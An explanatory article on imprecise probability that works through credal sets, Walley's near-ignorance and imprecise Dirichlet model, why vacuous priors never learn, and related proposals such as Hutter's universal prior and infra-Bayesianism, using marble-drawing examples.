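# Prior near-ignorance, the imprecise Dirichlet model and the limits of learning from sets of priors

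## Sets of probabilities, updating and what counts as learning

Prior near-ignorance is a way to begin a statistical analysis from very weak beliefs. The statistician starts with a large set of probability distributions, rather than the single one a conventional Bayesian would use, and updates every distribution in the set as data arrive. The method belongs to the theory of imprecise probability, which Peter Walley gave much of its present form in a 1991 book. In favourable cases, the statistician begins without committing to any answer and reaches precise answers as data accumulate. In other cases, some of them very ordinary, the answers never become more precise, however much data the statistician collects.

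The standard illustration is Walley's (1996) model problem of predicting the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag whose contents are completely unknown at the start. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, quotes Walley's two questions. The first is how probable it is, before any draws, that a marble drawn from the closed, shaken bag will be red. The second is what one can conclude about red on a future draw after six draws have come out blue, green, blue, blue, green, red.

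A single probability is an awkward answer to either question. Before the first draw, people usually treat the listed possibilities evenly. That gives red a probability of 1/2 if the list is "red" and "not red", but 1/4 if it is red, blue, green and "something else". Even when people agree on the list, the probability can be the same for someone who has seen no marbles and someone who has seen two hundred. With two colours and an even-handed prior, the probability of red is 1/2 before any draw and, as Bernard points out, 1/2 again after 100 reds and 100 blues.

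### Credal sets and their bounds

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents a state of belief. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi; Bas van Fraassen calls the same thing a "representor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

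When a bag contains only red and blue marbles, a distribution over the colour of the next draw is a single number p, the probability of red, and a credal set is an interval of such numbers. If someone knows only that between 20% and 50% of the marbles are red, the credal set is the interval from 0.2 to 0.5. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Red therefore has lower probability 0.2 and upper probability 0.5, and blue has 0.5 and 0.8. Either pair determines the other, because the lower probability of an event is always 1 minus the upper probability of its opposite. For someone who knows nothing about the proportions, the interval runs from 0 to 1, and the credal set is called vacuous because every probability lies within those bounds.

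Lower and upper expectations extend the idea from events to quantities. Suppose a ticket pays 6 euros if the marble is red and 1 euro if it is blue. Its expected value is 1 + 5p, so the interval from 0.2 to 0.5 gives it a lower expectation of 2 euros and an upper expectation of 3.50. Under the vacuous set the bounds are 1 and 6, the worst and best payouts. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* sets out Walley's interpretation of these bounds as prices. Under this interpretation, the lower expectation is the highest price up to which a person is willing to buy the ticket, and the upper expectation is the lowest price above which the person is willing to sell it. Between the two, the person is not committed to buying or selling.

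With more than two outcomes, the minimum expectation can be found by checking the corners of the set, because an expectation is linear in the probabilities. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) gives an example with blood groups A, B and O. The set contains every mixture that puts two thirds of the weight on the fixed distribution (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and one third on any distribution at all. It forms a triangle with corners (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). A bet that pays 1 on A, 0 on B and −1 on O has expectations of 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2 at those corners, so its lower expectation is −1/2 and its upper expectation is 1/6.

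Some definitions of a credal set require convexity, but Quaeghebeur applies the term to any non-empty set of distributions. Convexity does not affect the bounds, since a set and its convex hull always have the same lower and upper expectations, as Miranda notes. If the bag can only be exactly 20 per cent red or exactly 50 per cent red, for example, the lower and upper probabilities of red are still 0.2 and 0.5. Quaeghebeur warns that some decision rules do distinguish a set from its convex hull, but the worst-case rules in later sections depend only on the bounds.

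### The chances and the next draw

The proportions in the bag and the colour of the next marble are separate unknowns. In *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) imagine an infinite population, so that draws do not use it up, and define the chance of a category as its proportion in that population. The chances form a vector θ = (θ_1, …, θ_k) of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. They are facts about the bag, and a prior distribution on θ describes somebody's belief about those facts. This is why Bernard cautions his students that the subject deals in "probabilities about probabilities".

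A belief about θ implies a belief about the next draw X. If the chances were known, the probability of colour j would be θ_j. Since they are not, one averages over them:

P(X = j) = ∫ θ_j p(θ) dθ = E(θ_j).

The implication runs one way only, because very different beliefs about the bag can give the same prediction. Suppose three people each give red a probability of 1/2 in a two-colour bag. Ann is certain that exactly half the marbles are red. Ben regards every proportion as equally likely. Cleo thinks the marbles are either all red or all blue, with equal probability. After one red marble is drawn, the probability that the next is also red is E(θ²)/E(θ), where θ is the chance of red. This is 1/2 for Ann, 2/3 for Ben and 1 for Cleo. Ann cannot learn from any number of draws, while Cleo is certain of the colour of every marble after one. What a person can learn therefore depends on their belief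 about the chances, which we cannot infer from their prediction for a single draw.

Likewise, a credal set on the chances gives bounds on the probabilities for the next draw, and the lower probability of colour j is the lower expectation of θ_j. These bounds can be vacuous even when the set on the chances is not, and Walley's method of learning from near-ignorance relies on this.

### Updating one prior and updating a set

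For draws from a bag, the most convenient priors on θ are the Dirichlet distributions. One of them has the density

p(θ) ∝ θ_1^(s·t_1 − 1) × … × θ_k^(s·t_k − 1),

where s is a positive number and the t_j are positive numbers that sum to 1. The vector t is the mean of the distribution, so E(θ_j) = t_j, and t_j is also the predicted probability of colour j before any draw. The total weight s governs how tightly the distribution clusters around its mean.

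Updating takes one line of algebra. If N draws include n_j marbles of each colour j, the probability of that sequence given θ is θ_1^(n_1) × … × θ_k^(n_k). Multiply the prior by it, as Bayes' rule requires, and the exponents add. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with total weight N + s, and its mean gives the new prediction:

P(next is j | data) = (n_j + s·t_j)/(N + s).

The prior therefore acts like s earlier draws of which a fraction t_j had colour j. Equivalently, the prediction is a weighted average of the observed frequency n_j/N and the prior mean t_j, with weights N and s. Suppose s = 2 and the prior mean is 1/3 for each of the three colours in Walley's example of six draws. Red came up once, so its probability falls from 1/3 to (1 + 2/3)/8, or about 0.21. Blue rises to about 0.46, and green stays at 1/3 because it came up in a third of the draws.

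Generalized Bayes' rule updates a set of distributions by conditioning each member on the data. Suppose a person cannot choose between a prior mean for red of 0.1 and one of 0.9, both with s = 2, and so adopts the set of both priors and their mixtures. Before the draws, the bounds on the probability of red are 0.1 and 0.9. After the six draws, the two priors give (1 + 0.2)/8 = 0.15 and (1 + 1.8)/8 = 0.35, and the mixtures fall in between. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model admits every mean vector t, and with s = 2 its bounds on red go from 0 and 1 to 1/8 and 3/8.

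The rule must be applied to the distributions in the set, because applying it directly to the bounds can give wrong answers. Miranda illustrates this with a race between horses a, b and c. The lower probabilities of winning are 0.1 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.3 for c. For the pairs, they are 0.4 for "a or b", 0.6 for "a or c" and 0.7 for "b or c". Then a rumour spreads that c will not run. Dividing the lower probability of a by that of "a or b" gives 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, but the correct lower probability of a is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, reached when a has probability 0.1 and b has its maximum of 0.4. Similarly, the lower probability of b is 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45, so the upper probability of a rises from 0.3 to about 0.55. The interval for a widens from 0.2 to about 0.35, which shows that new information need not make a credal set more precise.

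In Walley's theory, the rule can also be stated in terms of prices. Let B be the event learned and f a quantity of interest. The lower expectation of f given B is the number μ for which a bet that pays f − μ if B happens, and nothing otherwise, has a lower expectation of 0. When B has positive lower probability, there is only one such number, and it equals the smallest expectation of f obtained by conditioning each member of the set on B. When B has lower probability 0, coherence (the requirement that a person's prices be mutually consistent and never add up to a sure loss) no longer determines this value, and Miranda observes that the most cautious admissible choice is the vacuous one.

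That exception matters for the marbles because a set containing priors with t_red arbitrarily close to 0 gives a red draw a lower probability of 0, although every prior in the set gives it a positive probability. The usual practice, which Quaeghebeur and others call regular extension, is to condition every prior in the set that assigns the data a positive probability. Bernard defends this practice for Walley's model using a theorem from the 1991 book that the lower bounds over a class of ordinary Bayesian priors are coherent with the lower bounds over their posteriors.

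### Three senses of learning

Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, describe learning as the use of data to move away from an initial state of ignorance. For a credal set, the most direct reading is that the gap between the upper and lower probabilities of an event shrinks as data accumulate. If two Dirichlet priors have the same s but their means for red differ by d, their predictions for red differ by s·d/(N + s) after N draws. In the example above, the gap fell from 0.8 to 0.2 in six draws, and after 98 draws it would be 0.016.

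Bounds can be close together and still far from the true chance, so a stricter standard requires both to converge on it. *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* (Martin, 2022) lists this among the properties of Walley's model, for independent draws from a fixed distribution. Without that assumption, the bounds can narrow without converging on any value. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a coin that lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The observer assumes independent flips with a fixed bias and uses Laplace's rule of succession, which is the Dirichlet prediction for two categories with s = 2 and both means at 1/2. After seven flips the rule gives heads a probability of 6/9, and eight tails follow. After fifteen it gives heads 6/17, and sixteen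 heads follow. For a set of Dirichlet priors with s = 2 and means of 0.1 and 0.9 for heads, the bounds are about 0.64 and 0.69 after 31 flips and about 0.33 and 0.35 after 63. The gap between the bounds shrinks, but both keep rising and falling as the runs alternate.

In the remaining sense of learning, which concerns decisions, an agent has learned if its choices become nearly as good as those of someone who knew the truth. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy for someone with that knowledge, and learning requires the average regret per step to approach zero as the number of steps grows. This can happen while the agent's probability bounds stay wide. For example, an agent wins a euro each time it correctly guesses the colour of a marble drawn from a bag that is 70 per cent red. If its bounds on the probability of red are 0.6 and 0.9, it guesses red every time,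 as it would if it knew the proportion, so its regret is zero.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee low regret either. Suppose an agent chooses which of two bags to draw from and earns a euro for each red marble. The first bag is 60 per cent red and the second 90 per cent. If the agent draws only from the first, it will predict its draws ever more accurately but earn 0.3 euros less per draw, on average, than it would from the second. It can go on doing this because its draws provide no evidence about the second bag. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that classical results on Bayesian convergence cover only what an agent observes under the policy it follows, so its beliefs about what would have happened under other policies may remain false.

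### Infra-Bayesianism

Laplace's rule fails on the coin with doubling runs because the observer's hypotheses include only coins with a fixed bias, so the true sequence is not among them. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents proposed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, starts from this problem. It grew out of Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment, and *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that agents in the real world normally face the same problem. The world is too complex for an agent to model exactly, especially if it contains the agent itself. Infra-Bayesianism therefore lets each hypothesis be a set of distributions, which can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For instance, a hypothesis might state that every even-numbered flip lands heads and allow any distribution over the odd-numbered ones. It is then correct about many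 worlds that the agent could never describe in full. The agent evaluates each course of action by its worst expected result over the set, so what it can achieve depends on which set is chosen. A set that is too small excludes the truth again, while one that is too large may make the worst case equally bad whatever the agent does. Infra-Bayesians call such hypotheses laws, and they state what an agent can learn about them in terms of regret.

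## Complete ignorance and why data cannot change it

The largest possible credal set contains every distribution, which makes it a natural way to represent the beliefs of someone who knows nothing. Walley argued from two principles about ignorance that it is the only way. The awkward consequence is that a person who starts with this set learns nothing from any amount of data.

### Symmetry and embedding

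According to the symmetry principle, someone who is ignorant about a set of categories has no reason to favour any of them, so swapping the categories' names should not change that person's beliefs. The embedding principle, as Piatti and colleagues state it, is that the probability of an event should not depend on the set of possibilities that includes it. For example, "red" should have the same probability whether the alternatives are listed as "not red" or as "blue" and "green".

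A single probability distribution can satisfy either symmetry or embedding, but not both. A person who gives red 0.3, blue 0.5 and green 0.2 satisfies embedding, since "not red" has probability 0.7 however we divide it, but violates symmetry. The uniform distribution satisfies symmetry but violates embedding, because its probability for red falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when we divide "not red" into blue and green. The two principles conflict because symmetry requires each of k categories to have probability 1/k, while embedding requires the probability of red to be the same for every k.

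The conflict also affects priors on the chances. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), Marcus Hutter considers someone who records objects as black, white or coloured and adopts a uniform prior over the three chances. This prior gives the chance of black, θ, a density proportional to 1 − θ, which favours small values. If the person had recorded only "black" and "not black", a uniform prior would have given θ a flat density, so the same ignorance leads to different beliefs about the same proportion.

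Bernard lists four standard priors for this situation. All are Dirichlet distributions with equal means, and they differ only in the total weight s. The table shows the probability of red under each prior after Walley's six draws, one of which was red.

| Prior | Total weight s for k categories | "Red" and "not red" | Red, blue and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes–Laplace (uniform) | k | 0.250 | 0.222 |
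| Jeffreys | k/2 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| Perks | 1 | 0.214 | 0.190 |
| Haldane | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Only Haldane's prior gives the same answer for both lists, but it has serious faults, described below. For the other three priors, the discrepancy shrinks as data accumulate. After 90 reds in 100 draws, the uniform prior gives red a probability of 0.892 with two categories and 0.883 with three. Violations of embedding therefore matter most when there are few data, which is also when a person most needs a good model of ignorance.

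### Why only the vacuous model satisfies both

Walley proved in his 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, that the vacuous model is the only coherent one that satisfies both principles. To see why, let p be the lower probability of red when the possible outcomes are listed as "red" and "not red", and divide "not red" into m − 1 separate colours.

1. By embedding, red still has lower probability p.
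2. By symmetry, each of the m colours has lower probability p.
3. By coherence, these lower probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Otherwise the person would pay more than a euro in total for m tickets, exactly one of which will pay a euro.

So p is at most 1/m, and since m can be as large as we like, p must be 0. The same reasoning applies to any event that is neither certain nor impossible, because embedding lets us merge its outcomes into a single category. The opposite event also has lower probability 0, so every such event has upper probability 1. A closed credal set that gives red an upper probability of 1 must include the distribution that gives red probability 1, and likewise for every other colour. Every distribution over the colours is a mixture of these.

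De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry*, reach the same result from a single, stronger principle. They require an ignorant person who accepts a bet to accept it after any transformation of the outcomes, including those that send several outcomes to one. Consider a bet that wins 1,000 euros on every colour except blue and loses one cent on blue. If we send every colour to blue, the bet loses one cent whatever the colour, and no coherent person accepts a certain loss. The ignorant person must therefore refuse the original bet and every other bet that could lose anything.

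Norton also concludes that complete ignorance cannot be represented by a probability distribution. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008), he represents it with a single "ignorance" value that he assigns to any uncertain outcome and to each of the narrower outcomes that make it up. Probabilities cannot work this way, because if "red", "blue" and "red or blue" all had probability p, then p would equal 2p, so p would be 0. By the same reasoning, every uncertain outcome would have probability 0, although one of them must occur.

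### Objections to the premises

The consequences of assuming symmetry, seemingly the safest premise, depend on how we interpret a credal set. De Cooman and Miranda compare two coins. You know that one is fair, and you know nothing about the other, which might even have two heads. Your beliefs about each coin should stay the same if we swap heads and tails, but for different reasons. For the fair coin, you have evidence of symmetry, so you are indifferent between a one-euro bet on heads and one on tails, and would exchange either for the other if someone added a cent. For the unknown coin, you have no evidence favouring either side, so you are undecided and need not agree to the exchange. A credal set can represent this difference, which is lost if you assign heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins.

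This distinction disappears if a credal set merely describes incomplete knowledge of a person's one true prior. De Cooman and Miranda point out that the true prior, and every candidate for it, would then have to be symmetric. With two colours, the only symmetric prior gives each colour probability 1/2. Walley's conclusion therefore requires treating the wide bounds as the person's actual state of belief. Someone who thinks that every rational person has a precise prior, however hard it is to discover, can accept symmetry and reject the conclusion.

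Embedding is more controversial. Walley defended this kind of invariance with cases in which we do not know what outcomes are possible and so cannot list them. The defence is persuasive for a bag of unknown marbles but weaker for a die, where everyone agrees on the six faces. The proof also requires that outcomes can be subdivided without limit, which in a real problem may be possible only by using irrelevant details. For example, we could divide blue marbles into scratched and unscratched, then divide the scratched ones by whether the scratch is on the left or right, and so on. Symmetry would then require us not to favour red over "blue with a scratch on the left". Most people would say they have a reason to favour red, because the other category is so much narrower. Walley's defenders can answer that anyone with such a reason is not completely ignorant. That answer protects the theorem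 but makes complete ignorance rarer than the marble example suggests. Piatti and colleagues themselves suggest that statisticians may have to give up the idea that both principles can hold in practice.

Another way to resist the conclusion is to keep a single prior and relax coherence. Haldane's prior is the limit of the Dirichlet distributions as s approaches 0, and its predicted probability for each colour equals that colour's observed frequency. It satisfies symmetry and embedding, and Hutter shows that it is the only Dirichlet prior that stays symmetric under every grouping of the categories. Jaeger, in *A Representation Theorem and Applications to Measure Selection and Noninformative Priors*, defends it as the distribution that encodes prior ignorance. However, its density integrates to infinity, so it is not a true probability distribution, and Bernard therefore classes it as incoherent.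 Its predictions also respond too fast to data. After a single red marble, it gives probability 1 to the next marble being red. Hutter calls such predictions unacceptably overconfident.

In *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter proposes a single prior that approximately satisfies invariance. Piatti, Hutter and their colleagues refer readers to it as a complementary view. The prior gives each computable value of θ a weight of 2^(−K(θ)), where K(θ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs θ. Simple values such as 1/2 get much more weight than values that take hundreds of digits to specify. Regrouping the categories changes the weights by at most a constant factor if a short program can carry out the regrouping.

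Part of the case for Hutter's prior is that the uniform prior has its own difficulty with learning. The uniform prior gives the hypothesis that all the marbles are red a probability of zero, which no run of red marbles can raise. If we put half the prior weight on that hypothesis and spread the rest uniformly, its probability after n red marbles in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 0.99 after 100. Hutter's prior likewise gives positive probability to every computable value of the proportion of red marbles.

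The proposal has a strong long-run guarantee. If the true chance is computable, the number of predictions that miss it by more than a given margin has a bound proportional to the length of its shortest program. The guarantee is much weaker for the first few draws. A difference of ten bits in program length changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, so two descriptions of the same problem can lead to very different initial predictions. K also cannot be computed exactly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents approximate invariance as the achievable goal, on the grounds that exact invariance under every regrouping makes a predictor overconfident. This is a good reason to relax embedding for someone committed to a single prior, but it does not count against the vacuous model, which satisfies embedding exactly and is too cautious rather than overconfident.

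### Why vacuous priors stay vacuous

Suppose a person knows that the marbles are independent draws from one bag but admits every prior distribution on θ, the chance of red. One of these priors puts all its weight on θ = 0.01. Red and blue are both possible at that value, so the prior gives any sequence of draws a positive probability and Bayes' rule applies. The rule can only redistribute weight among values that already have some, so the posterior is identical to the prior and the predicted probability of red is still 0.01.

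The same holds for every value of θ strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite sample, the updated set still contains a distribution that gives red a probability of 0.001, one that gives it 0.999, and others as close to 0 and 1 as we like, so the lower probability of red is still 0 and the upper probability is still 1. The argument works without the two priors that are certain of one colour, which the data may rule out. The bounds on any continuous function of θ also stay at its smallest and largest values. Piatti and colleagues attribute the general theorem to section 7.3.7 of Walley's 1991 book, where he shows that vacuous prior beliefs lead to vacuous posterior beliefs whatever the type and amount of data.

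If 90 of 100 marbles drawn are red, the observed sequence has probability 0.9^90 × 0.1^10, or about 8 × 10^−15, at θ = 0.9, and 0.01^90 × 0.99^10, or about 9 × 10^−181, at θ = 0.01. The data favour 0.9 over 0.01 by a factor of about 10^166. Generalized Bayes' rule does not use this factor when each value has its own prior. It conditions each prior separately and then takes the extremes of the results, so a prior that gave the data a very low probability counts as much as one that gave them a much higher probability.

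Removing the priors that put all their weight on a single value, which no evidence can change, does not solve the problem. Consider the priors that put weight w on θ = 0.9 and the rest on θ = 0.01, for every w strictly between 0 and 1. A person with any one of these priors can learn from data. If w is 10^−100, seeing 90 reds in 100 draws makes the person practically certain that θ = 0.9. But if w is 10^−170, the person still gives θ = 0.01 a posterior probability of more than 0.999 after the same draws. A larger sample would change that person's mind too, but the set also contains priors with far smaller values of w. If the true chance is 0.9, the posterior from each prior will eventually concentrate on 0.9, but no finite sample is large enough for all of them, so the lower probability of red remains 0.01.

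Data can have just as little effect on a smooth prior. A Dirichlet prior with a mean of 0.01 for red and a total weight of one million gives red a probability of 10,090/1,000,100 after the same data, which is still about 0.01. Bernard notes that if a set includes Dirichlet priors of every total weight, their mixtures can approximate any distribution on θ, and he concludes that "you never learn anything".

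### Which kind of vacuity prevents learning

A person can be vacuous about the next marble and still learn. Suppose that Cleo, who is certain that the marbles are all red or all blue, admits every probability for the two cases instead of treating them as equally likely. Her bounds on the probability that the first draw is red are then 0 and 1, but after she sees one red marble, both bounds for the next draw become 1. The person who admits every prior on θ starts with the same bounds but never narrows them, because that person does not share Cleo's certainty about the bag.

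Even a set that is vacuous about θ includes some definite beliefs. Because the draws are independent given θ, every prior in it gives "red then blue" the same probability as "blue then red". In de Cooman and Miranda's terms, the person has evidence of symmetry between the draws, though none between the colours. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2007), in *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, give a formula for the largest probability that a particular sequence can have in this situation. If the sequence has N draws, of which n_j are of colour j, the maximum is

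(n_1/N)^(n_1) × … × (n_k/N)^(n_k).

For red then blue, this is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A person who is vacuous about whole sequences lacks even this limit. That person admits every distribution over sequences of colours, including one that gives probability 1 to a particular sequence of 90 reds and 10 blues followed by a red, and another that gives probability 1 to the same 100 draws followed by a blue. Both are consistent with the data, but the first gives red probability 1 on the next draw and the second gives it probability 0, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1.

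The next table compares these two states with Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model for two colours and s = 2, before any draws and after drawing 90 reds and 10 blues.

| Starting beliefs | Next is red, before | Next is red, after | Next two are red then blue, before | Next two are red then blue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise Dirichlet model | 0 to 1 | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
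| Vacuous about θ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Vacuous about sequences | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Vacuity about θ therefore prevents learning, even when the person knows that every marble comes from the same bag. To avoid this, Walley proposed near-ignorance, which requires vacuous bounds on the next draw but not on θ.

De Cooman and Miranda's theorem covers any uncertain quantity, including θ. If someone is completely ignorant about θ in their sense, the theorem implies that the set of priors on θ must be vacuous, so no learning is possible. Near-ignorance avoids this only by applying the principles of ignorance to the colour of the next marble and not to the composition of the bag, although the composition is what is completely unknown in Walley's example. Piatti and colleagues accept in their 2007 paper that a person who uses the imprecise Dirichlet model is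 completely ignorant about the next outcome but not about the chances, because choosing Dirichlet priors with a fixed s already expresses a belief about them.

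## The imprecise Dirichlet model

Piatti and colleagues define a near-ignorance set of priors as a large closed convex set of densities on the chances θ that is vacuous about some quantities that depend on θ, but not about all of them. Such a quantity could be the proportion of red marbles in the bag, or the product of the proportions of red and blue. A credal set on θ is vacuous about a quantity f if its lower expectation of f is the smallest value f can take and its upper expectation is the largest.

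The set of priors must be vacuous about each θ_j to represent ignorance about the next marble, since E(θ_j) is the probability that the marble has colour j. The bounds for every colour are then 0 and 1, which satisfies both symmetry and embedding. The definition does not specify which other quantities should have informative bounds, and what a person can learn depends on that choice.

Walley's (1996) imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) fixes a positive number s and includes every Dirichlet prior with total weight s and a mean vector t whose components t_j are all strictly between 0 and 1. The possible mean vectors form a simplex, which is a line segment for two colours and a triangle for three, and t must lie in its interior, the open simplex. On the boundary some t_j would be 0, and the density would integrate to infinity, as Haldane's does. In the interior, every prior gives every finite sequence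 of draws a positive probability, so Bayes' rule can update them all. The family is not convex, but adding mixtures of its members leaves the bounds unchanged, as it does for any set of priors.

### Bounds on the next draw

After N draws, n_j of them of colour j, each prior in the set gives colour j a probability of (n_j + s·t_j)/(N + s) on the next draw. This increases with t_j, so the extremes come from priors whose t_j is close to 0 or to 1:

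lower probability of j = n_j/(N + s),

upper probability of j = (n_j + s)/(N + s).

No prior in the set reaches either bound, but some come as close as we like. Before any draws, N and n_j are both 0, so the bounds are 0 and 1. The bounds differ by s/(N + s) for every colour, and the observed frequency n_j/N always lies between them. Since this difference is 1 at the start and 1/2 after s draws, Bernard interprets s as the number of observations needed to halve the imprecision.

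We can think of the prior as s earlier draws, all red for the upper bound on red and none red for the lower bound. Equivalently, the IDM's predictions are the distributions we get by putting weight N/(N + s) on the observed frequencies and the remaining s/(N + s) on any distribution. Quaeghebeur's triangle of blood-group distributions is this set of predictions, with s = 2, after observing one person with group A, one with B and two with O.

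For Walley's six draws, the bounds on red are 1/8 and 3/8 with s = 2, and 1/7 and 2/7 with s = 1. Chel Hee Lee recomputed Walley's figures and compared them with the predictions from the uniform and Jeffreys priors under three lists of colours. The table also includes results for a larger sample with nearly the same proportion of reds.

| Model | List of colours | 1 red in 6 draws | 17 reds in 100 draws |
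|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, s = 1 | any | 0.143 to 0.286 | 0.168 to 0.178 |
| IDM, s = 2 | any | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.167 to 0.186 |
| Jeffreys | red, blue, green, other | 0.188 | 0.172 |
| Jeffreys | red, not red | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Jeffreys | light red, dark red, not red | 0.267 | 0.177 |
| Uniform | red, blue, green, other | 0.200 | 0.173 |
| Uniform | red, not red | 0.250 | 0.176 |
| Uniform | light red, dark red, not red | 0.333 | 0.184 |

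All the single-prior predictions in the table fall within the bounds for s = 2, but predictions based on a longer list of colours can fall outside them. If we distinguish twenty shades of red, the uniform prior gives red a probability of 21/27, or 0.78, after the six draws. If we distinguish twenty other colours instead, it gives 2/27, or 0.07.

Merging or splitting categories does not change the IDM's inferences, as long as s does not depend on the number of categories. If we stop distinguishing blue from green, their prior weights s·t_blue and s·t_green add up, and the result is a Dirichlet distribution with the same s. A single prior fixes how the weight is divided among the categories, so splitting red into shades changes red's share, whereas the IDM includes every possible division. Walley presents this invariance as a general requirement on inference, the representation invariance principle.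 It extends embedding from prior beliefs to conclusions drawn from data, which should not depend on the list of outcomes used to describe the data.

The bounds for the next draw are bounds on the expected proportion of red marbles, not a range of likely values for the proportion itself, which remains very uncertain after six draws. Lee gives a 95 per cent interval for the proportion of 0.003 to 0.659 with s = 2 and 0.008 to 0.583 with s = 1. The uniform prior for two categories gives 0.013 to 0.527. With s = 2, the hypothesis that at least half the marbles are red has a lower probability of 0.008 and an upper probability of 0.227.

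### What the model assumes about the bag

Before any draws, the IDM is vacuous about more than the next marble. Piatti and colleagues note that the expectation of any positive whole power of θ_j has bounds of 0 and 1. The R-th power of θ_red is the probability that the next R marbles are all red, so the event that the next thousand marbles are all red has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Bernard adds that the model is vacuous about whether θ_j exceeds any given value between 0 and 1, and so about whether more than half the marbles are red.

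The model does express an opinion about mixtures of colours. Consider the probability of drawing red and then blue, which is the expectation of θ_red·θ_blue. Under a prior with mean vector t, the first marble is red with probability t_red. After one red, the probability of blue is s·t_blue/(1 + s). Multiplying the two gives

E(θ_red·θ_blue) = s·t_red·t_blue/(s + 1).

Two positive numbers that sum to at most 1 have a product of at most 1/4, so the upper expectation is s/(4(s + 1)). This is 1/8 for s = 1 and 1/6 for s = 2. It approaches 1/4, the upper expectation for someone who is vacuous about θ, only as s grows without limit. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) gives a general formula for the expected product of any powers of the chances, which implies the same result.

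Suppose the bag contains only red and blue marbles. With s = 2, red then blue and blue then red each have a probability of at most 1/6, so the first two marbles match with a probability of at least 2/3. Ann, from the first section, was certain that the bag was half red and half blue, so she would give each of those orders a probability of 1/4 and a match a probability of 1/2. The IDM therefore excludes her prior. It includes Ben's, which treated every proportion as equally likely and gives red then blue a probability of exactly 1/6.

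The variance of θ_j under a Dirichlet prior is t_j(1 − t_j)/(s + 1). If s = 2 and the mean for red is 1/2, the standard deviation is about 0.29. A prior in the set can therefore concentrate on bags in which nearly all the marbles are one colour, but not on any particular mixture of colours.

### Why the model learns

Priors that put most of their weight on bags that are nearly all one colour seem as resistant to evidence as those that prevented learning in the vacuous model. With two colours, s = 2 and t_red = 0.99, the prior puts about 93 per cent of its weight on bags that are more than 99 per cent red. Under this prior, the next marble has a 0.99 probability of being red, the same as under a prior that puts all its weight on a proportion of exactly 0.99.

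After one blue marble is drawn, the two priors give different predictions. The likelihood of blue is 1 − θ, where θ is the proportion of red, so it falls to zero at the corner of the simplex where every marble is red. The Dirichlet prior concentrates its weight near that corner. Multiplying by the likelihood removes nearly all of that weight, leaving less than 2 per cent on bags that are more than 99 per cent red. The probability of red on the next draw drops from 0.99 to 1.98/3 = 0.66 under the Dirichlet prior, but stays at 0.99 under the other.

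A Dirichlet prior still responds to the evidence when its mean is made more extreme. As t_red approaches 1, the posterior after one blue marble approaches a fixed distribution with density 2θ, and the probability of red approaches 2/3. The upper probability of red in the IDM therefore falls from 1 to 2/3. In the sets that could not learn, however, there was always a prior extreme enough to be almost unaffected by a given sample. The argument depends on a blue marble having a likelihood of exactly zero at the corner where all marbles are red, which is no longer true if the observer can mistake one colour for another.

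If all N marbles drawn so far have been red, the data are consistent with the priors that most favour red, so the upper probability of red stays at 1. The lower probability is N/(N + s), which rises towards 1 as N grows. With s = 2, it is 1/3 after one draw and about 0.98 after 100. For a colour that has never appeared, the lower probability stays at 0 and the upper probability falls as s/(N + s).

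Predictions further ahead can remain imprecise for much longer. After 100 reds in a row, the lower probability that the next 100 marbles are all red is 1/2 with s = 1 and about 1/4 with s = 2, while the upper probability is 1 in both cases. Bernard gives a similar example for hypotheses about the chances. If none of 100 marbles is red, the probability that red makes up more than one marble in a thousand lies between 0 and 0.905 with s = 1. After N draws without a red, the upper bound is 0.999^N, so it takes about 4,600 such draws to bring it below 0.01. The sample size needed for a precise answer depends on the question, and Bernard uses the example against the common claim that the choice of prior hardly matters in a large sample.

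### The dispute over s

Every conclusion from the IDM depends on s, which the statistician has to choose without help from the data. A larger s gives wider bounds, which always contain those for a smaller s. According to Bernard, the model should be cautious enough to include the answers from reasonable alternative methods, but not so cautious that its own answers are useless. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) records that Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. With 100 draws, choosing 1 or 2 barely affects the prediction for the next marble, but with six draws the gap between the bounds is 1/7 for s = 1 and 1/4 for s = 2.

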